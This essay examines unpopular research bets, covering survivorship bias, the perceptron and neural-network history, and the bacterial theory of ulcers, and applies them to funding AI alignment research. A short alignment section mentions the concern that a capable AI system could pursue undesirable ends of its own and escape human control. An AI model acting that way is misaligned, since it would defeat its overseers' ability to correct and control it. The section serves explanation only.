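# Unpopular research bets that proved right or wrong, and how alignment funders should weigh them

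## What a contrarian research bet is and why its record is hard to read

A contrarian research bet is a research direction that a minority pursues while most experts in the field consider it unpromising. Neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI, were such a bet for decades. So were many ideas that experts correctly dismissed and hardly anyone now remembers. Research funders have to choose among such bets before they know the outcomes. Funders of AI alignment research make that choice in a young field with little agreement on what will work.

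A research bet is contrarian if, when it was made, qualified people had looked at the direction and thought little of it, whether or not it later succeeded. A topic nobody has thought of is neglected but not contrarian, and an idea that only the general public dislikes does not count either. The same direction can be contrarian in one field and ordinary in another.

### True, worth pursuing, short of money

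People arguing about contrarian bets tend not to distinguish between whether the idea is true, whether it is worth pursuing, and whether it received too little money, though these questions can have different answers.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, use the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means holding that the evidence makes it likely to be true, or at least justifies treating it as true. Pursuing it means spending effort on developing and testing it, which a researcher can do without believing it. Physicists, for example, study the Ising model of magnetism knowing that it grossly distorts real magnets. Similarly, an analogy with another success is a decent reason to investigate an idea, even though it is a poor reason to believe it. An idea is therefore "worth pursuing" if it merits research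 effort, whether or not it is probably true. Past success cannot be the test of this, because a new programme cannot have had much success before anyone has developed it (*What Should We Do in Science?*).

Duerr and Fischer judge whether an idea is worth pursuing by something like an investment calculation. The evaluator weighs the cost of the work against its expected gain, which depends on how valuable the possible results are and how likely the work is to reach them. A project that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be a better choice than a safe one if its possible results are valuable enough. In a few cases, even failure is valuable. From the 1980s until the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether or not it found the particle.

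Whether an idea deserved more funding depends partly on what else the money could have supported. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that whether a direction is worth pursuing depends on whose goals it serves, and that the answer for one scientist may differ from the answer for a whole community. In their budgeting example, two theories look equally promising and better than a third, but one of the two would use the entire budget, while the other is cheap enough to fund alongside the third. The best choice may then be to fund the cheaper favourite and the third theory, leaving the expensive favourite with nothing even though nobody has found any fault in it. Evidence that an idea was good, or even right, therefore doesn't show that it received too little money unless we also know what the money bought instead. An idea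 that turned out false may also have deserved more than it got, if its prospects looked good by the standards of its day.

### Four outcomes

A field or funder can back or neglect an idea, and the idea can be right or wrong. These four outcomes leave very different records.

| | The idea was right | The idea was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backed | A textbook success that soon looks inevitable | A dead end, mostly forgotten |
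| Neglected | A famous vindication if somebody revives it, silence if nobody does | Silence |

Physicists have largely forgotten their field's failed ideas, even those that once had wide support. In the popular story of late nineteenth-century physics, the science was nearly finished until Planck and Einstein revolutionized it by working on a couple of small remaining problems. *Scientific History and the Lessons for Today's Emerging Ideas* (MIT Technology Review, 2012) points out that this story leaves out the many mainstream ideas of the period that turned out to be badly wrong. Failed ideas that were unpopular to begin with are even less likely to be remembered.

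Neglected ideas that proved right make good stories. Gregor Mendel worked out rules of heredity in 1866, biologists ignored them, and two botanists rediscovered them three decades later. Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* cites Mendel among the examples people use to show that truth wins in the end, but objects that such stories "reflect a selection bias". Some collections select openly for scientists who were right. The science journalist Matt Kaplan's book *I Told You So!*, which he summarises in *The Greatest "I Told You So" Moments in History*, is about scientists who suffered ridicule, exile or prison for being right. A similar book about scientists who were ridiculed for being wrong would be difficult to research and even more difficult to sell.

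Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from bets that succeeded, because everyone has forgotten the failures. Dahl (2026) describes how it arises in research, commenting on a study that compared ideas from language models with published human papers. The models proposed far more "bridge" ideas, which join two neighbouring lines of work. Dahl objected that published papers include only the projects that survived, while others were dropped in lab meetings, abandoned after a failed first attempt, or rejected by funders and reviewers. If bridge ideas are easy to think of and easy to reject, they will be rare in print even if human researchers have them often. Dahl offers this explanation as a possibility, not an estimate. If one in twenty ideas of some kind survived, a statistician could in principle correct for the bias by counting each survivor as twenty, but nobody has observed the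 survival rates. Dahl suggests sampling the "idea graveyard" of rejected submissions, abandoned drafts and unfunded proposals.

The same reasoning applies to contrarian bets, where the missing quantity is the base rate, or the share of all contrarian bets that turn out right. A reader of vindication stories will guess it far too high. There is also an error of unknown size in the other direction. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026), a modelling study of scientists who adopt whichever theories appear successful, raises the possibility that choosing this way eliminates excellent ideas. An excellent idea that is never revived produces no vindication story and looks the same as a bad idea that died, so neglect tends to destroy the evidence of whether it was a mistake.

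### The date of the verdict

Whether a research bet counts as right or wrong depends a good deal on when one asks and on what instruments exist by then.

In 1815 the English physician William Prout proposed that the atoms of every element are clusters of hydrogen atoms. If so, every atomic weight should be a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Many came close, but others did not, even when measured by the best analysts of the following century. Chlorine's, for example, was about 35.46. In his speech for Francis Aston's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, printed with Aston's *Mass Spectra and Isotopes* (1922), H. G. Söderbaum recounted that the more exact the measurements became, the more definitely chemists regarded Prout's hypothesis as disproved.

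Then Aston built the mass spectrograph, which sorts charged particles by their charge-to-mass ratio. He used it to show that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, or isotopes, with weights of 35 and 37, so its fractional atomic weight was an average. Better weighing could never have revealed this, because chemical methods could not separate the isotopes. A chemist who rejected Prout's hypothesis in 1860 was following the evidence competently.

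It isn't clear that this proved Prout right. Söderbaum himself noted that the hypothesis had returned in a different form, with two kinds of basic particle, protons and electrons, instead of one. Hydrogen, which Prout had thought was the building block of the other elements, deviated slightly from the whole-number rule. The discovery of the neutron in 1932 then overturned the 1922 picture of the nucleus.

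Another reason for caution is that contrarians are often declared vindicated by someone who came later and was working on something else. The historian Hughes (2009) describes an example in *Making isotopes matter*. When Aston and his superior J. J. Thomson found in 1912 that neon left two traces instead of one, they took the heavier gas for a new element. They named it "meta-neon", apparently after a substance in a theosophical book, *Occult Chemistry*. Aston spent the next years trying to separate the two gases, and was surprised by how many isotopes his new instrument revealed in 1919. He traced the history of isotopes back to Prout only afterwards, in a 1922 book. Frederick Soddy, who had proposed the idea of isotopes, later complained how easily people assume that "things which look obvious after a discovery were just as obvious before".

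Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in computing where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ideas that lose this way can be recorded as failures until suitable machines exist.

Citation records suggest that late recognition is fairly ordinary. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) studied some 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They measured how far its citations fell below that line in each year, divided the gap by that year's citations (or by one, if there were none), and added up the results. A paper that is rarely cited for decades and then cited heavily scores very high. Most papers scored low, but the scores formed a continuous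 range with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. Many of the extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, including a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson that received little notice for over a century.

These numbers bear on contrarian bets only indirectly. Citations measure attention rather than truth, and a paper may go unread without anyone having dismissed it. The sample also has survivorship bias, since it contains only papers with at least one citation. Still, a funder who makes a final judgment after ten years will count some eventual successes as failures. Supporters of any failed idea can just as easily say that its time has not yet come, so a verdict is usable only if it includes a date.

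### AI alignment and its agendas

AI alignment, in the broad sense, is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This is difficult because a modern system acquires its behaviour through training on large amounts of data, and its developers cannot tell from the result what it will do in a new situation. Researchers use the word for several technical aims, and Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three: that a system reliably does the tasks people give it, that its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that a very capable future system does not pursue undesirable ends of its own and escape human control. The phrase "AI alignment" came into use around 2016 among researchers concerned with the third. These aims can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors makes it more reliable, but someone who fears a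 takeover may object that it also makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

An alignment agenda is a research programme with such an aim. Some researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. Others have AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot the false claim. Agent foundations, long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, is mathematical research on ideal reasoning and agency. Both difficulties described above are acute for alignment agendas. Whether "most qualified people" think an agenda unpromising depends on which aim they have in mind, and an agenda meant for systems more powerful than today's may have no clear date by which to judge it until those systems exist.

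### What a weak sign is worth

Funders must decide before they know whether a bet is right, so they look for signs. A sign is a feature that is visible before the outcome and more common among right bets than wrong ones. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 contrarian bets are right. A certain sign appears in 80% of the right bets and 40% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | All | Share right |
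|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 40 | 380 | 420 | 9.5% |
| Sign absent | 10 | 570 | 580 | 1.7% |
| All bets | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

Seeing the sign raises the chance that a bet is right from 5% to only about 9.5%. The sign is twice as common among right bets as among wrong ones, so seeing it doubles the odds from 1:19 to 2:19.

A biographer who studied only the 50 successes would find the sign in 40 of them and could truthfully report that four in five great contrarians shared it. Yet more than 90% of the bets with the sign fail. The 80% figure is useless unless we also know how often the wrong bets had the sign, and nobody wrote those bets up. If 80% of them had it, the sign would leave a bet's chance of success at 5%. If only 10% had it, the sign would raise that chance to about 30%.

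Even a sign this weak can be useful. Suppose each bet costs one unit and returns 20 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A funder who backs all 1,000 bets spends 1,000 units and breaks even. One who backs only the 420 bets with the sign spends 420 units and gets 800 back, or about 1.9 for each unit spent. The 580 bets without the sign would have returned roughly a third of their cost. Selecting on the sign raises the success rate by only four and a half percentage points, but that is enough to turn a break-even investment into a good one, even though 380 of the 420 funded projects fail and the funder misses ten that were right.

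The result is sensitive to the base rate. If only 1% of the bets were right, the same sign would raise the chance to about 2%, and the funder would recover 0.4 units for each unit spent. Anyone who acts on a sign of this strength is therefore also relying on a guess about the base rate, which survivorship bias pushes upward.

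## Neural networks from rejection to dominance

A neural network is a system of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most AI researchers gave up on the approach in the late 1960s, and many gave up on it again in the 1990s. After 2012 it became the field's dominant approach. It is now a standard example of a contrarian bet that proved right, though the experts who dismissed it had better reasons than people usually credit them with.

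### The perceptron

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a machine called the Mark 1 perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). It had 400 light sensors, which fed 512 "association units" through fixed and largely random wiring. The association units fed eight output units, and only these last connections could change. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, added up the results, and fired if the sum reached a threshold. Each adjustable weight needed its own small motor, so 512 of them took up a room.

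During training, if an output unit failed to fire when it should have, the trainer slightly raised the weights of its active connections, and if it fired wrongly, the trainer lowered them. In 1960 Rosenblatt proved that this procedure always finds a correct set of weights in a finite number of steps if one exists. Researchers later disagreed about how often such weights exist.

ONR presented the project to the press in July 1958, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine eventually to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In the demonstration, a simulation on an IBM computer identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and it was correct 97 times out of 100.

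Rosenblatt has had a reputation for overselling ever since. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based partly on interviews with the participants, shows that Rosenblatt was much franker in his technical writing. His 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including separating a figure from its background and training networks with more than one layer of adjustable connections.

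### What Minsky and Papert proved

Rosenblatt's main critics were Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. They began a mathematical study of the perceptron's limits around 1963 and published it in 1969 as the book *Perceptrons*. Papert later acknowledged that they were partly motivated by their belief that research on neural networks was wasting funding and effort.

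The simplest limitation concerns a task called "exclusive or", in which a unit with two inputs must fire only when exactly one of them is on. If the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold is *θ*, firing when either input is on alone requires *w*₁ ≥ *θ* and *w*₂ ≥ *θ*. The unit must not fire when both are off, so *θ* > 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*θ* > *θ*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which it should not do. Since no choice of weights and threshold works, the unit cannot be trained to do the task.

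Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this "hidden" unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then sends a signal of −2 to the output unit. If both input weights are 1 and the output threshold is 0.5, the output unit receives 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are, so it fires only when exactly one input is on. Researchers knew this years before the book. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks, recommended adding layers, and noted that nobody had a general method for training them.

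Minsky and Papert went further and asked how many points of an image a single association unit has to receive input from. They argued that a perceptron is interesting only if this number stays small as images grow. The number grows with the image for two tasks that an ordinary computer program does easily. A perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even only if at least one unit receives input from the entire image. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs some units that receive input from hundreds of points on a grid of 100 by 100.

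They also considered units that each take input from only a small patch. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a small change at either end would join them, but making both changes would separate them again. As with exclusive or, each change alone must push the perceptron's total over the threshold, but both together must not. Since the total is a sum and no patch covers both ends, making both changes pushes it higher still, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

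Minsky and Papert proved nothing about networks with several adjustable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people also can't see at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, and that Rosenblatt's group had never regarded the single-layer machine as more than a first step. Both points were fair, but Block had no method for training the more complicated machines.

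### Where the money went

Popular histories still blame the book for the first "AI winter", a long break in neural network research and its funding. *The Perceptron* (2026), an article from the Indian Institute of Science, says the book's critique triggered it.

The dates don't fit this account well. Olazaran describes three main American projects, and two of them had ended before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent the early 1960s trying to train networks with two adjustable layers. In Widrow's words, they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and by the mid-1960s they had moved on to signal processing. A group at the Stanford Research Institute switched to symbolic robotics when its neural network funding ran out in 1966. Only Rosenblatt carried on. But Minsky had been making his arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, so he may have influenced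 these decisions well before the book came out.

Symbolic AI had found a much richer sponsor in the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to the historian James Fleck, ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964 and concentrated it on a few centres such as MIT. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, recalled that his agency could offer grants of around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. But a Cornell colleague remembered Rosenblatt receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to serve a direct military need, appeared in the Pentagon's budget for 1970. Olazaran could not establish exactly when the support fell.

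Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971. Nearly all AI research that relied on US government money lost funding in those years, according to the Open University, so the cuts did not single out neural networks.

### Back-propagation and a second decline

A few people kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg and Geoffrey Hinton. Much of this work was in neuroscience and psychology, where symbolic AI was less dominant. Engineers who needed machines to recognise patterns had good alternatives. According to the pattern-recognition site 37steps, for almost 25 years these engineers critically questioned anyone who presented work on multilayer networks.

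The missing training method was back-propagation. A hidden unit that either fires or doesn't gives no indication of how close it came to doing the other. If its response varies smoothly instead, calculus shows how much a small change in any weight would change the network's final error *E*. The calculation starts at the output and works backward one layer at a time, and the procedure then shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

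Δ*w* = −*η* ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. This generalises a rule for single-layer networks that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. Paul Werbos described the method in a doctoral thesis in 1974, but it became widely known only when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published it in 1986. It showed that Minsky and Papert's intuition about additional layers was wrong.

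The revival was real but limited. Hinton's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, sum up the 1980s as "lots of hype plus a few real applications" and link the decline of the 1990s to how well other machine-learning methods worked on modest-sized datasets. Many AI researchers had never been convinced. Graeme Hirst, a colleague of Hinton's in Toronto, recalls in Toronto Global's *The Toronto Region AI Origin Story* that when Hinton arrived in 1987, the predominant view was that neural networks "were going nowhere".

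### The Canadian programme

Hinton moved to Toronto with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds networks of researchers at different universities. He has since said that he would never have moved without it (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2019). In 2004 he, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Hinton led it for ten years, and Yann LeCun was another early member. Its first summer school brought 28 selected participants to Toronto for a week in 2005 (Sandusky, 2024). CIFAR renewed the programme in 2008 (CIFAR, *Learning in Machines & Brains*), four years before its members' great success.

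Published figures for what this cost differ by a factor of ten. Some accounts give about 10 million Canadian dollars over ten years, others about 10 million a year. The larger figure may come from repeating the smaller one without "over ten years". Sandusky's account, written for CIFAR itself, gives no amount. About a million dollars a year is the most plausible figure for the original programme, but it has no firm source. A figure of $125 million also appears in connection with CIFAR and AI, but Computer Graphics World's *Facebook Announces Major AI Commitment to CIFAR* shows that this was the budget of a national AI strategy that the government gave CIFAR to run in 2017, after the bet had already succeeded.

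It is also hard to say how much difference CIFAR made. Most of the testimony comes from CIFAR and the people it funded, and Hinton also had support from Canada's science research council.

### AlexNet

In December 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton presented AlexNet, a network with about 60 million weights trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. In that year's ImageNet contest, its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet mostly used old techniques, but it was trained with more labelled data than earlier networks and on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that perform many simple calculations at once.

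Most machine-learning researchers had not expected this. They had regarded deep networks, those with many layers, as computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant, according to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026). In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded a conference on deep networks. Of 5,359 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences in the previous decade, only 65 submitted a paper to it that year. Within a few years the topics of the older conferences had moved towards those of the new one.

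### Rival institutions or missing hardware

Would more money in the 1960s and 1970s have brought this forward? The answer depends on why the field gave up.

Minsky and Papert had proved results about single-layer machines, but people took their book, *Perceptrons*, as a verdict on neural networks in general. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority. Olazaran's best evidence is the mismatch between the proofs and how people read them. Papert himself wrote in 1988 that AI researchers had almost inevitably treated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad". If Olazaran is right, the funding decisions helped create the consensus that seemed to justify them, and money for multilayer research could have sustained a serious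 rival to symbolic AI.

But Olazaran's own interviews also support a simpler explanation, that people left neural network research mainly because the problem was too hard. Widrow, who wanted multilayer networks to work and had no stake in symbolic AI, said he left because he couldn't train them. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR and defended him against MIT, thought that the large machine Rosenblatt wanted "would have been pointless" with the technology of the time. Olazaran's thesis rules out this explanation in advance because it starts from the principle that technical superiority is the result of a controversy's end and so cannot be its cause.

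The other view is that neural networks had to wait for data and computing power, which would make them an example of Hooker's "hardware lottery". By rough arithmetic, computing power was a much tighter limit for some networks than for others. TD-Gammon, a small network that learned to play strong backgammon in the early 1990s, took about 2 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations to train. A leading supercomputer in 1970 managed about ten million operations a second, so it would have needed about 23 days. AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken the same machine nearly 1,600 years.

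No grant could have produced AlexNet on 1970s hardware. But nobody had even a small working multilayer network by then, and to build one, researchers needed a training method more than a bigger machine. Funding a few mathematicians to look for that method might have brought back-propagation forward by a decade, and would probably have achieved much more than funding the larger perceptrons that Rosenblatt had in mind.

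Even if back-propagation had been developed earlier, neural networks might not have succeeded much sooner. Researchers had the method from 1986 and still needed another 26 years. The graphics processors came from the games industry and the photographs from the web, and no funder of neural network research could have paid for either. But for fairly little money, a funder could keep a small group of capable people working until the hardware arrived.

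### Who adapted after 2012

The takeover also let researchers measure what happens to the majority when a contrarian bet succeeds. Bao and colleagues followed the same 5,359 researchers from 2003 to 2022. They measured persistence by using a language model trained on scientific papers to score, from 0 to 100, how similar the titles and abstracts of a researcher's papers from one year were to those of the researcher's earlier papers. They did this for each year in which the researcher published at the two older conferences. A researcher who began using deep learning on the same problem would score as having moved. They measured impact by how a paper's citations ranked among all papers from the same conference and year.

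Before 2013, persistence had no detectable relation to impact. Afterwards, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower and about 0.28 more papers a year. These figures compare each researcher with themselves in other years and adjust for their co-authors and previous performance. The negative association with impact was close to zero until 2015 and then tended to grow.

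The higher output is not surprising, because researchers who stay with familiar methods don't lose time learning new ones. Unfashionable topics explain only part of the loss of impact, since about four-fifths of it remained when Bao and colleagues compared papers on the same topic in the same year. They could not tell how much of that remainder reflected better work and how much reflected the changing tastes of reviewers and readers.

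Prolific researchers adapted most slowly. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence. Long-standing teams were also slower. Earlier citation success made very little difference, so it is too strong to say that successful people resist change. Persisting was also not obviously a mistake for them, since a researcher's number of papers multiplied by their citation rank still increased with persistence.

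These are correlations, and the one for impact is fairly fragile. It comes from the roughly 2,700 researchers with enough papers to compare. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of researchers who were similar before 2013, the more persistent member of each pair published about 0.84 more papers a year, but the difference in impact shrank to one percentile point and was not statistically significant. The penalty also disappears if everyone who stopped publishing at these conferences is assumed to have had no impact, though the team considers that assumption extreme.

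The study is also not evidence against stubbornness in general, because it measures how close researchers stayed to their own earlier work, whatever that was. Someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and continued would count as persistent. Researchers whose earlier papers were already close to deep learning published more after 2012 and had less need to move. The penalty for persistence is an average, mostly over people who had been in the majority, so it is weak evidence about whether a minority should hold on.

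### What a funder could have known in 1970, 1995 and 2005

In 1970 a well-informed funder could have known that single-layer networks had severe limits, that more layers would remove some of them, and that capable people had tried to train such networks and failed. Refusing Rosenblatt a large machine was reasonable. But anyone who read the book closely would also have seen that its judgement on multilayer networks was a guess, and that it described the question as worth settling. A small grant to look for a training method would have been defensible even for a funder who expected it to fail. As in the budgeting example of Šešelja and colleagues, it would have been cheap enough to fund alongside the favoured approach.

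By 1995 the training method existed, and neural networks could read handwritten digits and play backgammon, so the old objection no longer held. The new objection was that other methods often did as well or better on the data people had. That was a good reason for an engineer to use something else, but a weaker reason to stop research, because computers were getting cheaper every year and nobody knew how networks would perform with far more data. Optimists had no strong evidence either. In 1992 Hinton had predicted in Scientific American that many new applications would become feasible "sooner or later", which gave funders no date by which to check the prediction.

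In 2005, ImageNet was still four years away, and nobody had shown that graphics processors would make such a difference. The CIFAR proposal was largely about how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, so the programme's success in commercial AI was not quite what the institute had been asked to fund. A funder could see a group of researchers with real achievements, a technique whose main practical obstacle was getting cheaper to overcome, and a modest request. If the programme really cost about a million dollars a year, even a small chance of a major result would have justified it. But the same calculation would have justified many other cheap programmes with able advocates, including ones that came to nothing.

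## Stomach ulcers, moving continents and mRNA vaccines

Besides neural networks, people who defend unpopular research often cite the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, continental drift, and the messenger RNA (mRNA) technology behind the best-known Covid vaccines. In the popular version of each story, a stubborn minority beat a complacent majority. How much of that is true depends on what the majority's best argument was, what evidence the minority had, what support it lacked, and what finally changed people's minds.

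### The usual story about ulcers

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid, often made worse by stress. The main cause turned out to be a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and antibiotics can cure the disease. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors in Perth, Australia, proposed the bacterial cause in the early 1980s and received a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

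Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* summarises historians' usual account of ulcer research before Warren and Marshall. From the late nineteenth century, researchers investigated acid and bacteria in parallel, with neither theory clearly ahead. Then in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and reported no bacteria in their stomach linings. His stain was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, but other doctors trusted the result and largely ignored stomach bacteria until Warren and Marshall's work.

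Philosophers of science liked this story because each doctor in it reasonably believes a large study, yet medicine as a whole is wrong for decades. Kevin Zollman used it to illustrate a well-known model of how scientists share results.

But nobody had checked whether Palmer's study had this effect, and some details didn't fit. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had warned that the type of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper, yet his colleagues apparently didn't object. If many of them had been working on the bacterial theory, somebody should have noticed the problem.

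### What researchers were publishing before Palmer

To test the story, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched PubMed, the main database of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 filed under the causes of peptic ulcer. They found 184 papers, obtained 163 and discarded one as misfiled. They converted the remaining 162 to searchable text, looked for any word containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria), and read each passage to check whether it concerned the bacterial theory. For comparison, they also searched for "acid".

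"Acid" appeared in 145 of the 162 papers, and "spiroch" appeared in none. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers. Three of them merely listed bacteria among several other factors, and the idea received serious attention only in the fourth, a British study from 1946.

A broader search of PubMed also suggests that there was almost no research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers left for Palmer to stop. In 1943–53, ten papers mentioned peptic ulcers together with a word beginning with "bacter", and most of them were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. In the following eleven years there were 13, but the number should have fallen if Palmer had ended an active line of research.

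The search covered only English-language journals, and software rather than people had indexed 80 of the records, so it may have missed some relevant papers. Since it begins in 1943, it cannot show when the bacterial theory declined or whether it had ever been popular. Rejected applications for money to study stomach bacteria would not appear in journals either, and Radomski and colleagues suggest looking for them. Still, four papers out of 162 is so few that the usual story is probably wrong despite these gaps.

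A better explanation is that the bacterial theory had already failed several tests. In 1907 and 1908 Fenton Turck linked ulcers to a common gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought spread through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses. His work was influential, but researchers who used his technique could not reproduce his results either. His treatment was surgery to remove the infected sites, which was dangerous and could never remove them all. Critics also pointed out that many people with such infections were healthy. By 1940 his theory was discredited. Both men had picked the wrong microbe, and Rosenow was looking for it outside the stomach, but their colleagues could see only that claims about bacteria kept failing.

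Meanwhile, research on acid was producing treatments. Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion. Vagotomy remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Other researchers studied stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. By 1950 many thought ulcers resulted from a combination of factors, which usually didn't include bacteria.

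Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing even after 1954, because it had open questions to work on and its supporters could have answered each of the main objections with methods of the time. For example, they could have replied to Palmer's result that Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and recommended a silver stain for detecting them. Repeating part of Palmer's study with that stain would have cost little. As with multilayer neural networks in 1970, a sensible funder could have paid for the test even while expecting a negative result.

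### A doctor who was right and looked like a quack

At least one doctor did ask for a test of his treatment. On the website Science-Based Medicine, Kimball Atwood tells the story of John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town who began treating ulcers in 1958 with a pill that combined antibiotics with vitamin A. Lykoudis eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results, but his surviving notes do not record how each patient fared, and he never identified the bacterium the pill was supposed to kill. The drug regulator and several companies turned him down. In 1967 he proposed a trial to the health minister in which 50 patients would get his pill and 50 the usual treatment. He wrote that he understood why the authorities would not approve the pill, but not why they would not test it.

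They refused again. The following year a disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined Lykoudis, and he died in 1980, shortly before Warren and Marshall began working together. Atwood thinks the authorities treated Lykoudis unfairly, but notes that Lykoudis closely resembled promoters of worthless cures, who offer testimonials, find political allies and say they only want a fair trial. It still isn't certain that the pill worked, though Lykoudis's biographers consider it plausible, mostly because of what doctors learned later.

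Lykoudis was making the same distinction as Laudan, between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Doctors had good reason not to prescribe his pill, but a trial with 100 patients would have been a modest effort to find out whether it worked.

### What Warren and Marshall had to overcome

By the early 1980s the case that acid caused ulcers was even stronger. Drugs that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo, according to Atwood. Most doctors also believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive there for long. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, which suggested that something besides acid was involved.

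Warren, a pathologist, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979. Marshall, a trainee who was new to stomach medicine, joined him in 1981. Their first 34 attempts to grow the bacteria failed because laboratory staff threw the cultures away after two days. The 35th culture stayed in the incubator for five days over the long Easter weekend of 1982, and the bacteria grew.

*Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984) reported finding the bacteria in 58 of 100 patients, including all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. If the infection had nothing to do with these ulcers, a result like this would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the study could not show which came first, since the bacteria might prefer a stomach that was already damaged. *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach* (Rollason, Stone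 and Rhodes, 1984) examined 310 samples in Birmingham, England, and found that the bacteria were associated with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not with ulcers. In 1984, the two papers together gave readers good reason to be interested in the idea that the bacteria caused ulcers, but not much reason to be convinced of it.

Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984, after failing to infect pigs. He started vomiting within about a week and developed gastritis, but not an ulcer, so the experiment proved less than people often assume. It showed that the bacteria could infect a healthy person and inflame the stomach.

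Treatment trials changed most people's minds. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) describes the first large one, which Marshall, Warren and others began in 1985 with 100 patients who had a duodenal ulcer and the infection. Each patient received either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, a metal long used in stomach medicines, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. Ulcers healed in 92% of the patients whose bacteria had disappeared and in 61% of the others. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 21% of the first group and 84% of the second.

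These differences are large, but the researchers had randomized only the treatments, so patients who cleared the infection may have differed from the rest in other ways. Critics objected that bismuth might protect the stomach lining directly. Bismuth also darkens the stools, so patients could guess what they were taking. An Austrian trial published in 1993 avoided both of these problems by leaving bismuth out. Ulcers returned in 85% of the patients who took only an acid-reducing drug, and in 2% of those who also took antibiotics. In February 1994 a panel at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

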